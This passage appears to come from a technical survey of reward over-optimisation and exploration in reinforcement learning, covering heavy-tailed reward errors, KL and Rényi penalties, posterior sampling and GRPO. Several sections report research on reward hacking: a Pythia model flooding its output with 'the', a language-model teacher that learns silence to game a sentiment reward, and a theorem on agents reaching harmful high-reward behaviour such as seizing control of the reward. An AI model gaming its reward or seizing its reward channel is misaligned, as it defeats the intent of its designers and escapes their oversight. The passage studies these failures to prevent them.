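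They produced a case of this by training a small language model, Pythia 1B, with such a target. A reward model stood in for the intended reward, and the proxy was that reward plus a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" rather often. Later the word filled much of its output and the proxy reward passed a billion. The researchers had built the error in, and limiting the reward to a fixed range would have prevented the failure. However, such limits can distort the objective in other tasks. A trading agent with capped rewards, for example, may be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

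### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

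Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for texts that Starling scored very highly. The best one scored only about 2.6 above Llama's average, and Llama would write it with probability about e^(−1340). A policy that used it in 1% of responses would be 13.35 nats from Llama and would raise the average reward by 0.026. At the same distance, a policy could instead give only the best 1 in 600,000 of Llama's ordinary responses, which would raise the average reward far more.

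This is good but limited evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and the researchers inferred that the error is probably light-tailed from the tail of the reward, which is what they measured. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that widely used open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts similar to their training prompts.

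To see what would happen otherwise, Zhang and colleagues made the tails heavy artificially by raising the size of each proxy reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but widens the gaps between high rewards. With the 8th power, for example, rewards of 2 and 3 become 256 and 6,561. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these rewards and scored the results with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, the stronger reward model's score rose at first and then collapsed, while the proxy reward generally kept climbing.

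They compared this with penalties based on the *Rényi divergence*,

D_α(P‖Q) = [1/(α − 1)] ln Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α),

which approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1 and weights large probability ratios more heavily as α grows. At α = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²). For the power-law policies in the table, that gives 9.2, 11.5 and 13.8 nats, a rising cost where the KL divergence falls. With α between 2 and 10, the judge's score generally rose and then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a limit on Rényi divergence limits the gain in proxy reward for any tail that falls at least as fast as e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ. This includes many heavy tails, though not power laws.

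Part of the advantage may come from a stronger penalty, because the experiments used the same coefficient for every α, and the Rényi divergence with α above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence. The experiments also used a reward model as the judge, and that model has its own errors.

### Why light tails are not enough

Light tails are fully reassuring only under further assumptions. Kwa and colleagues proved that the optimal policy's intended reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, but their proof assumes that the error and the intended reward are independent and both light-tailed, and that the intended reward has no upper bound. Independence means that bad responses are no more likely than good ones to receive a large error.

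Optimizing a proxy can fail even when its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Suppose quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The proxy scores responses within one standard deviation of the average with normal errors of standard deviation 2, and scores all others exactly. A score above 6 is then over a million times as likely to come from a middling response with a large positive error as from a response whose quality exceeds 6, so keeping only the highest scores selects almost entirely middling responses.

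Kwa and colleagues favour this kind of dependence as the explanation for the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, because the reward models they tested seemed light-tailed. They acknowledge that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy tails while the open ones did not.

Two papers from October 2026 tested tails and dependence in best-of-n sampling, where the proxy picks one of n responses. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, using six recent reward models. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. If both sets of scores are normal, with means μ_c and μ_w for correct and wrong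 answers and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If correct answers score 1 higher on average than wrong ones, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, n* is about 260. Beyond that, adding candidates makes a correct choice less likely, even though neither distribution has a heavy tail. In some of the real data, accuracy did fall as n grew.

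In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analysed best-of-n as n grows, when the intended reward has an upper limit. With independent normal errors, the chosen response approaches the best possible quality. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, quality levels off, and with heavy-tailed errors it falls back to the average for random choice. But if the errors are normal and vary most for bad responses, best-of-n can end up worse than random choice. On public data covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and code, they found few declines in quality, all in code generation.

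That data had only 32 responses per prompt, so it provides little evidence about larger n. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, with a mildly heavy-tailed error, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall. Both papers study selecting from a fixed set of responses. Training under a KL penalty also favours high scores, but the same errors could affect it differently.

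### Close to an imitation, far from the person

Even if the proxy's errors are harmless in this respect, the base policy may be the wrong policy to stay close to. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that a language model's base policy is a prediction of human behaviour. Training the base policy makes D(trusted‖base) small, and the penalty keeps D(learned‖base) small. Neither limits D(learned‖trusted), the divergence the designer cares about.

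Their example involves a single yes-or-no choice. Suppose a trusted courier never drives through the gate into the street. The base policy, trained on her deliveries, gives this a probability of 1%, because it has too little data to rule it out. The learned policy copies the base policy exactly. Then

D(trusted‖base) = ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats,

D(learned‖base) = 0,

D(learned‖trusted) = ∞.

The last figure is infinite because the learned policy sometimes does something the courier never does. It would still be infinite if the 1% were any other positive probability, so the first two figures can be made arbitrarily small without changing it.

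### Simple behaviour after a new event

In this example the policy misbehaves only 1% of the time. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an optimiser that seeks out behaviour the imitator has not ruled out. Their imitator is an ideal Bayesian that considers every computer program that might be producing the trusted person's actions. It gives each program a prior probability of 2^(−length), with the length in bits, and predicts with their weighted average. This method, *Solomonoff induction*, cannot be computed exactly, but it formalises very careful and open-minded prediction.

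One of these programs always goes round the seedlings. Another goes round them until the first snowfall and straight through from then on. Its description is 10 bits longer, so its prior probability is 1/1,024 of the first program's. A million deliveries without snow leave that ratio unchanged, because both programs predict every one of them equally well. When snow first falls, the imitator therefore gives the straight route a probability of about 0.1%.

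A policy that goes straight through on that day incurs a penalty of about 6.9 nats. The imitator then gives the second program all the weight and predicts the same action at every later crossing, so those crossings add no penalty. Averaged over 1,000 crossings, the penalty is 0.007 nats each.

The theorem generalises this. Let E be an event that has just occurred for the first time, U the agent's utility function, such as its total reward, and v any value below the highest that the agent could expect. Then some policy achieves more than v while its KL divergence from the imitator, over the whole rest of its life, is at most

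Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits.

K is again Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest program length, and ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers a few fixed pieces of code and does not depend on the event or the length of the agent's life. The proof has four steps:

1. For every program that might describe the trusted person, construct a variant that behaves identically until E occurs and then switches to a policy that achieves more than v. The variant finds this policy by searching, for which it needs U and the number vξ.
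2. The variant is at most Δ bits longer than the original, so its prior probability is at least 2^(−Δ) times as large.
3. Until E occurs, the original and the variant make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weight. When E occurs, the variants together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight.
4. The imitator therefore gives every later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it. The logarithm of the ratio between them never exceeds Δ bits, so neither does its average, the KL divergence.

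If Δ is 30 bits, a budget of 21 nats is enough for near-optimal behaviour for the rest of the agent's lifetime. More training data helps only because more simple events have already occurred, so the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so even the logarithm of the logarithm of time eventually overtakes it. The agent can also copy the base policy, without incurring any penalty, until such an event occurs.

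The theorem shows only that the agent can score highly. This is dangerous if near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, such as seizing control of the reward. Cohen and colleagues consider this fairly plausible for advanced agents. Limiting the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart but does not help here, because utilities in their theorem already lie between 0 and 1. A Rényi penalty would not help either, because step 4 limits every probability ratio and so keeps the Rényi divergence of any order within Δ bits. Limiting total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse. Cohen and colleagues proved that under such a limit the agent raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted one.

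### The silent teacher

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher talking with a student. The open model Mixtral 8x7B wrote the student's lines and also served as the teacher's base policy. After each student reply, a second model rated how positive the reply sounded, and the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 based on that rating. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

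With an ordinary per-token penalty, the teacher either found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty hardly mattered or never learned anything. The researchers therefore built the policy so that its total KL divergence from the base policy over an episode could not exceed a fixed budget. They trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat teachers because it had learned too little.

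The teachers with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing back, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Short turns also left room for more replies, and the teachers switched from double to single line spacing to fit in even more. The first few silences used most of the budget. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, the base model predicted more of them, so further silences used little. The teachers with 10 nats moved the same way, but their budget was too small to make silence certain.

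Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the teacher with the larger budget, counting the base model as a budget of zero:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

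A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a model always do something that the base model does in one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 includes a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the teachers were further from real human behaviour than from the base model's imitation of it, as in the example of the gate. They are judging what is plausible, since nobody measured how often such conversations occur in the training data.

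The researchers then doubled the episodes to 512 tokens and kept the total budgets the same, which halved the budget per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although a smaller budget per token might be expected to keep the teachers closer to the base model. Once a teacher has used some of its budget to switch to silence, a longer conversation only adds more silence. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence of an episode instead of the average per token.

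The experiment supports the claim that an imitator gives some probability to simple behaviour that people would not show, and that training can exploit this. It did not test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they maximise reward. The theorem depends on this link, which lets an optimiser reach dangerous behaviour with little penalty. Silence was probably the best policy in the experiment, but it is simple for reasons unrelated to reward. Mixtral is also not an ideal Bayesian predictor, and Cohen and colleagues considered both the model and the training too weak to show the failure exactly as the theorem describes.

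### A pessimistic imitator

Their proposed remedy is to change the base policy. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over the programs that might describe the trusted person, so an action keeps some probability if any of them allows it. A *pessimistic* imitator, which Cohen and other colleagues had developed in 2022, gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible program gives it. Suppose three programs are plausible:

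| Action | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go round | 1 | 0.98 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Go straight | 0 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0 |

The minimums add up to 0.7. With the remaining probability of 0.3, the imitator asks a person what to do.

To decide which programs are plausible, the imitator ranks them by posterior probability. It keeps a program if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that program and all those ranked above it. If α is below δ times the prior probability of the program that truly describes the trusted person, then with probability at least 1 − δ that program always stays in the set. The minimum can then never exceed the true probability of any action, and it follows that

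D(learned‖pessimistic) ≥ D(learned‖trusted).

Any limit on the left side is therefore also a limit on the right side. If the trusted person would never do something, the pessimistic imitator gives it a probability of zero, so a policy under any finite KL limit can't do it either. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The change does not prevent catastrophic Goodhart, because a policy can still greatly increase the frequency of a response that the trusted person would produce once in a billion times.

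The drawback is that the agent sometimes has to stop and ask. If the true program is 100 bits long and δ is 1%, α must be below about 10⁻³², so a vast number of programs may count as plausible and may agree on little at first. The sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking is finite over an infinite lifetime, so requests become rare but need not stop. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy this condition and lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. Staying close to human behaviour could also keep an agent from greatly surpassing people.

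Computing the minimum exactly is impossible in practice, because the imitator would have to weigh every possible program. In 2024 Cohen and colleagues had no tractable approximation, so they could not test the remedy, though they had tested the problem. They suggested training several models and taking the minimum over those. But if all the models make the same mistake, the minimum contains it too. Cohen and colleagues were reluctant to rely on this method where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant hypothesis.

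## Exploration without and with prior beliefs about the environment

Every method for handling a flawed reward assumes that the learner receives some reward. When reward is sparse, random exploration may not find any in a practical amount of time.

### A lock with ten steps

Suppose the delivery robot must pass through ten rooms in a row. Each room has four doors. One leads onward, and the other three lead back to the street and end the attempt. The robot gets a reward of 1 for leaving the tenth room by the right door and nothing before that. If it picks doors at random, it succeeds with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about once in 1.05 million attempts. The ε-greedy rule does no better at first, because all its value estimates are zero.

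If the robot remembers which doors led to the street and never uses them again, it tries 1.5 wrong doors per room on average and three at most. It therefore fails about 15 times, and never more than 30, before it gets through.

This shortcut assumes that the robot can tell the rooms apart and that a door that once led to the street always will. If the ten choices were digits on a keypad that shows only whether the whole code is right, remembering every failed code would only halve the average number of attempts, to about 524,000.

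### Regret

Researchers compare exploration methods by their *regret*, the total reward that a learner loses by not following the best policy from the start. Over K episodes,

Regret(K) = Σ [V* − V(πₖ)],

where V* is the expected return of the best policy and V(πₖ) is that of the learner's policy in episode k. In the lock, the robot with a memory has an average regret of 15. A robot that picks doors at random until it succeeds, and then repeats what worked, has an average regret of about a million.

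Over a long run, how fast regret grows matters most. A learner that settles on a second-best policy loses the same amount in every episode, so its regret grows linearly. If regret instead grows with the square root of the number of episodes, K, then a hundred times as many episodes lead to only ten times the regret, and the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Measuring performance by regret assumes that later success can outweigh any loss, so regret is a poor measure in environments with irreversible mistakes.

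### Novelty bonuses and endless noise

One way to direct exploration is to reward the agent for actions it has rarely tried. A simple *novelty bonus* adds β/√n to the reward for an action the agent has now taken n times in the same state. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 the first time and 0.1 the hundredth. Unlike a potential-based bonus, it can change which policy is best, but it shrinks as the counts grow, so the original reward eventually determines the best policy.

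Counting visits stops working when states rarely repeat, as with camera images. Many methods therefore train a network to predict what the agent will see next and use its prediction error as the exploration bonus. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists four causes of such errors. Too little data is the only one that is a good reason to explore. The others are randomness in the environment, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best predictor.

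Randomness causes the best-known failure. Suppose the bonus is the squared prediction error, and the robot finds a coin that it can flip. The best prediction is always 0.5, so the bonus stays at 0.25 for every flip. With γ = 0.9, endless flipping is worth 0.25/0.1 = 2.5, while an unexplored room ten steps away, with a single bonus of 1, is worth only 0.35, so the robot keeps flipping the coin. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after a television showing static. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) did not find the problem in its experiments on games, but confirmed that randomness could be a problem by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel.

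*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the first remedy to 1991. It rewards the agent for a fall in prediction error instead of for the error itself. The error on the coin never falls, so the agent gets no reward for watching it. Another remedy predicts only features that the agent can affect, but it fails if the agent holds the TV's remote control. Random network distillation trains a network to predict the output of a second, fixed network with random weights. That output is always the same for a given image, but a screen of static keeps showing new images.

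The problem is still a test case in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), which rewards improvement in the agent's predictions. Half the cells in its grid show 200 new random binary digits on every visit, so even a perfect model has an error of about 7.07 (√200 × 0.5) on those cells.

### What human players already know

A novelty bonus rewards an agent for trying anything unfamiliar. People are more selective, and Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this selectivity helps in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and takes it to a door. The only reward comes at the door. They then redrew the game in several ways, each of which kept players from using particular kinds of prior knowledge but left the game's structure and shortest solution unchanged. They recruited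 120 people online for each version and told them nothing about the goal.

| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
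| Same confusing background, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of this visual knowledge hidden | 20 | 40 | about nine times the original |

Turning the game on its side or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about three minutes. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of the 120 players did in the version with plain blocks.

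Dubey and colleagues concluded that the most important prior is that distinct objects are worth investigating, followed by the expectation that things that look alike behave alike. Knowing what an object is, or what one can stand on and climb, mattered less. This ranking is less certain than the large effects, because the researchers hid similarity only in a version that already had the confusing background. That background added 2.9 minutes, and hiding similarity added another 2.9. In the hardest version, so many players gave up that they raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

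A curiosity-driven agent was trained on smaller versions of the games to check whether the redrawn ones were simply harder to see. In a pilot game, people needed about 3,000 actions with normal pictures and 6,500 with meaningless ones, while the agent needed about 4 million with either. Hiding meanings, objects or climbable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent. Hiding similarity nearly doubled its training time, probably because its convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, which builds in a similarity prior.

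Dubey and colleagues recommended building such knowledge into learning algorithms, which developers can now attempt with pretrained models. They also showed how it can mislead. In another game, 30 players assumed that a princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward because it found prizes hidden in empty space.

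### Posterior sampling

A designer can state beliefs about the world as a probability distribution over environments, just as a reward prior is a distribution over reward functions. For the lock, this distribution might give each of the four doors in a room a probability of 1/4 of being the right one. The agent then has to use these beliefs to choose actions, but calculating the best balance between learning about the environment and collecting reward is usually intractable.

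*A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000) proposed a simple substitute. At the start of each trial, the agent draws one environment at random from its current belief distribution. It works out the best policy for that environment, follows it for the whole trial, then updates the distribution based on what it saw. This method is called *posterior sampling*, and in problems with a single state it is also called Thompson sampling, after a 1933 paper.

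Strens argued that keeping one hypothesis for several steps makes exploration consistent. Suppose the robot believes there may be a prize at one end of a long corridor but does not know which end. If it drew a new hypothesis at every step, it would keep turning round, but with one hypothesis per trial it would walk to one end and find out whether the prize is there.

The smallest example is a *two-armed bandit*, a choice between two actions with unknown chances of success. Let the robot choose each morning between a left and a right entrance, where a caretaker lets it in with some fixed probability. It earns 1 if it gets in. Its prior treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each entrance, so it starts by choosing left half the time. Two rounds might go like this:

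| Round | Chance drawn for left | Chance drawn for right | Choice | Result | Probability of choosing left next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.35 | left | refused | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.71 | right | admitted | 1/6 |

After the refusal at the left entrance, Bayes' rule weights each possible success probability p there by 1 − p, which lowers the average p from 1/2 to 1/3. After the success at the right entrance, it weights each p there by p, which raises the average to 2/3. The last column gives the probability that a new draw for left will exceed a new draw for right.

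A greedy robot would compare only the averages and go right. Suppose the true chances are 0.9 on the left and 0.6 on the right. The greedy robot's estimate for the right would probably settle near 0.6, well above its estimate of 1/3 for the left, so it might never try the left again and would lose 0.3 a day on average. Posterior sampling goes left with probability 1/6 at this stage, and it gives up on an entrance only as evidence accumulates against it.

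Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved a limit on regret for full decision processes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected regret after T steps is at most of the order of

τS√(AT log(SAT)),

where τ is the length of an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The proof uses the fact that, given everything seen so far, the sampled environment and the real one have the same probability distribution. The best achievable return is therefore the same in both on average, and regret equals the average gap between the return that the agent's policy would earn in the sampled environment and the return it earns in the real one. That gap shrinks as the agent gathers data on the actions it takes.

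They also tested posterior sampling on RiverSwim, a chain of six states with a small reward at one end and a much larger one at the other, which the agent can reach only by swimming against a current. Over 10,000 steps in episodes of 20, posterior sampling had a regret of about 69, compared with about 1,260 for UCRL2, which plans for the most favourable environment consistent with the data.

### When the prior is wrong

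The bound applies to regret averaged over environments drawn from the agent's prior. A designer has only one environment, and the prior may give it little weight. If the prior gives the real environment probability p, regret there is weighted by p in the average, so it can be at most 1/p times the bound, or a thousand times the bound when p = 0.001. Regret per step still falls towards zero in the long run, provided the prior did not rule the environment out.

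Giving the true model a low prior probability can increase regret less than proportionally. In simulations with two actions and a finite set of candidate models, *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (2015) found that regret grew in proportion to √(1/p), where p is the prior probability of the true model, as its theory predicted. Making the true model a hundred times less probable made regret about ten times as large.

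Even so, the long run may be longer than the time the agent has. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) describes a choice between safe actions that succeed half the time and risky ones that may succeed three quarters of the time. The agent will act T times, and its prior gives each risky action only a 1/T² probability of succeeding that often. For T = 1,000, that is one in a million. The agent will almost certainly never try a risky action, so if one is better, the agent loses an average of 1/4 in each of the T rounds. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) explains that standard worst-case guarantees for Thompson sampling avoid this by assuming a diffuse prior that makes the agent try every action often enough.

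If the real environment lies outside the prior, more data may not help. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyzes Thompson sampling with two actions and two candidate models, both of which may be wrong. Suppose model X predicts an average reward of 5 for going left and 3 for going right, while model Y predicts 2 and 4. Left is then the better action under X, and right is better under Y.

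If the true averages are 5 for left and 4 for right, each model is correct about the route it recommends. The agent ends up certain of one of them, and which one depends on early luck. If it settles on Y, it goes right forever and gets 1 less on average each time than it would by going left, because it no longer takes the route that would show Y is wrong.

If the true averages are 3 for left and 2 for right, each model overestimates the route the agent takes when following it. Going left yields about 3, which is closer to Y's prediction of 2 than to X's of 5. Going right yields about 2, which is closer to X's prediction of 3 than to Y's of 4. The evidence therefore always favours the model the agent is not following, so its beliefs fluctuate forever, and each time it goes right it gets 1 less on average than it would by going left.

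In the remaining case, one model fits better on both routes and the agent becomes certain of that model. This is harmless if acting on it leads the agent to take the better route. For larger sets of models, Dai and colleagues expect agents to settle on one or a few models more often than fluctuate among many.

### Ensembles with fixed random networks

An agent that sees the world through a camera cannot list all possible environments. It can instead use an ensemble of neural networks, each of which estimates the value of every action. In *bootstrapped DQN*, each network trains on a different random part of the agent's experience. For each episode, the agent picks one network at random and takes the actions to which that network assigns the highest value. Disagreement between the networks serves as a measure of the agent's uncertainty.

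If the agent has never received a reward, however, every network trains only on zeros, whichever sample of the data it gets. All the networks may then learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited. Their agreement about those places looks like certainty, but it isn't based on any evidence from them.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) fixed this by adding a second network, with random weights that never change, to each member of the ensemble. Training adjusts only the first network, so that the sum of the two fits the data. Suppose the fixed networks of three members output 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1 for some room. Once the robot has found the room worthless, training brings the outputs of the other networks to about −0.4, 0.2 and −0.1, and all three sums are about zero. Before that visit, nothing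 forces the outputs to cancel, so the sums can differ. When the robot follows the first member, it may head for the room even from many steps away. For linear models with normally distributed noise, a version of this procedure draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior.

One test of the method used a grid of N rows in which the agent drops one row per step and moves left or right. The agent earns a reward of 1 only if it moves right every time, but each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, so early experience teaches it to avoid the correct action. Random play needs about 2ᴺ episodes to find the reward, which for N = 20 is 1.05 million, the same as in the lock. Ensembles without the fixed networks did better than the ε-greedy rule but failed on large grids. With the fixed networks, learning time grew roughly as N³ in grids of up to 60 rows. On a second task, in which the agent had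 to swing up and balance a pole, this method was the only one in the comparison to achieve a positive score.

The fixed networks contain no knowledge of the task. They keep the agent from concluding that an unseen place is worthless, but the players in Dubey and colleagues' study knew much more than that.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) compared newer methods on Deep Sea, a standard version of this grid. With 20 rows, an ensemble of 20 networks, each paired with a fixed partner, needed about 5,200 episodes. The paper proposes replacing the ensemble with a single network. It also confirmed that resampling the data without a prior gives the agent no incentive to seek out unvisited states.

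Neural networks can only approximate a posterior, and a close approximation is not always good enough. Suppose the exact posterior gives a 1% probability that the left entrance is better, and the approximation gives 0%. The KL divergence of the approximation from the exact posterior is only 0.01 nats, but the agent never tries the left entrance. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (2019) uses this construction to prove that an arbitrarily small error can produce linear regret.

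van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, asked whether the prior itself was at fault. They sampled networks from an approximate posterior and varied its *temperature*. At temperature t, the method raises each probability density to the power 1/t, so at t = 0.1 odds of 2 to 1 become 1,024 to 1. In theory, t = 1 should work best. In four small Atari-style games, performance improved as the temperature fell, even in the game on which the researchers had tuned the method at t = 1. On Deep Sea too, an ensemble of single best estimates did better than samples from the posterior. Understating the uncertainty thus helped, even in a task designed to test exploration.

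Most such methods assume that network weights follow a normal distribution. In agents trained on 18 tasks, extreme weights were more common than this assumption implies. Switching to a Laplace prior, which has heavier tails, improved performance with almost no extra computation. A prior fitted to the weights of networks trained on other tasks did better still, and almost closed the gap between t = 1 and t = 0 in three of the four games. This prior carried knowledge from one set of tasks to another, but only about how the weights of trained networks are distributed.

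The remaining difficulty is the likelihood, which here describes how large the network's errors are expected to be. Tests rejected the usual normal distribution in every environment, and the real distribution differed between environments and changed during training. With a likelihood fitted to the errors of agents that had already learned each game, t = 1 did better than t = 0 in three games, but both did much worse than with the normal likelihood and the learned prior. In the fourth game, the agent learned nothing.

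## Learned behaviour and pretrained models as guides to exploration

### Behaviour priors

An agent that has solved many related tasks can learn the behaviour their solutions share and start exploring from it. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala et al., 2020) calls this shared behaviour a *behaviour prior*. Each task has its own policy, and all the tasks share one prior. As with the KL penalty on language models, each policy earns its reward minus a penalty for its KL divergence from the prior, but here the prior also learns from the policies.

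Let π₀ be the prior, and let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest penalised return available in task i after action a in state s. With a penalty weight of 1, the best policy for the task is

πᵢ(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) exp(Qᵢ(s, a)).

Conversely, the best prior for a given set of policies is a mixture of them. Following it is equivalent to picking a task at random and following that task's policy. If half of the robot's deliveries go to an east gate and half to a west gate, the prior gives each direction a probability of 0.5 at the junction between them. Once the robot has turned west, only the west-gate policy fits its moves so far, so the prior has it continue west.

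A prior that mixes the policies for 100 equally common tasks gives every solution at least a hundredth of the probability that the task's own policy gives it. Each policy is therefore at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the prior. An agent that follows the prior without knowing which task it faces will follow the right policy about once in 100 attempts.

To generalise across tasks, the prior must have less information than the policies. If it were told which task the agent faces, it could copy each policy exactly instead of generalising, and the penalty for deviating from it would be zero. What the prior can learn therefore depends on what information the designer withholds. Tirumala and colleagues tested this with a simulated legged robot that had to walk to targets and move objects. A prior given only the robot's joint positions and velocities can learn how to walk but not where to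 go. If it is also given information about the objects, it can learn to approach them. Tirumala and colleagues report that restricting the prior's information in such ways can speed up learning.

A behaviour prior can also slow learning down, as the lock with ten rooms and four doors per room illustrates. Suppose the robot's earlier buildings mostly had the onward door straight ahead. Its prior now picks that door with probability 0.9 and each of the other three with probability 1/30:

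| Rooms where straight ahead is right | Chance of getting through in one attempt |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 3 |
| 8 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 5 | 1 in 41 million |
| 0 | 1 in 590 trillion |

Picking doors at random succeeds on average once in 1.05 million attempts. A prior that favours the door straight ahead does better than that if this door is the right one in at least seven of the ten rooms. If the prior gives the right door zero probability, a policy penalised for its KL divergence from the prior never tries that door.

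### Groups that teach nothing

A pretrained language model is also a policy learned from earlier data, in this case a great deal of text. When RLVR starts, this model produces all the answers that the trainer scores. The usual algorithm, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), weights each answer by how far its reward rᵢ is above or below its group's average r̄, divided by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards:

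Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, worked out the weights this gives when rewards are 0 or 1. If m of G answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of about √((G − m)/m) and each wrong one gets about −√(m/(G − m)). One correct answer among eight gets 2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each, so a rare success has a strong effect. But if all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every weight is zero.

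If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight contains no correct answer with probability (1 − p)⁸. For p = 0.01 that is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, gives this figure and those for three other values of p. The last column adds the probability of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts, 1 − (1 − p)²⁵⁶:

| Chance of solving the problem in one attempt | Groups of eight with no correct answer | Pass@256 |
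|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98.4% | 40% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 92% |
| 5% | 66.3% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 43.0% | over 99.9% |

At p = 0.01, the model will very probably solve the problem given 256 attempts, but 92% of its training groups carry no information about how to solve it. A group would need 69 samples to have an even chance of containing a correct answer. Without the base model's knowledge, p would be far smaller, because random text almost never contains a correct proof or calculation.

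### Does training teach anything new?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only to solve familiar ones more reliably. According to Zhou, a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues found, across several algorithms, model families and kinds of task, that trained models did better than their base models when given one attempt but could do worse when given many. This suggested that training mostly redistributes probability among answers the base model could already give.

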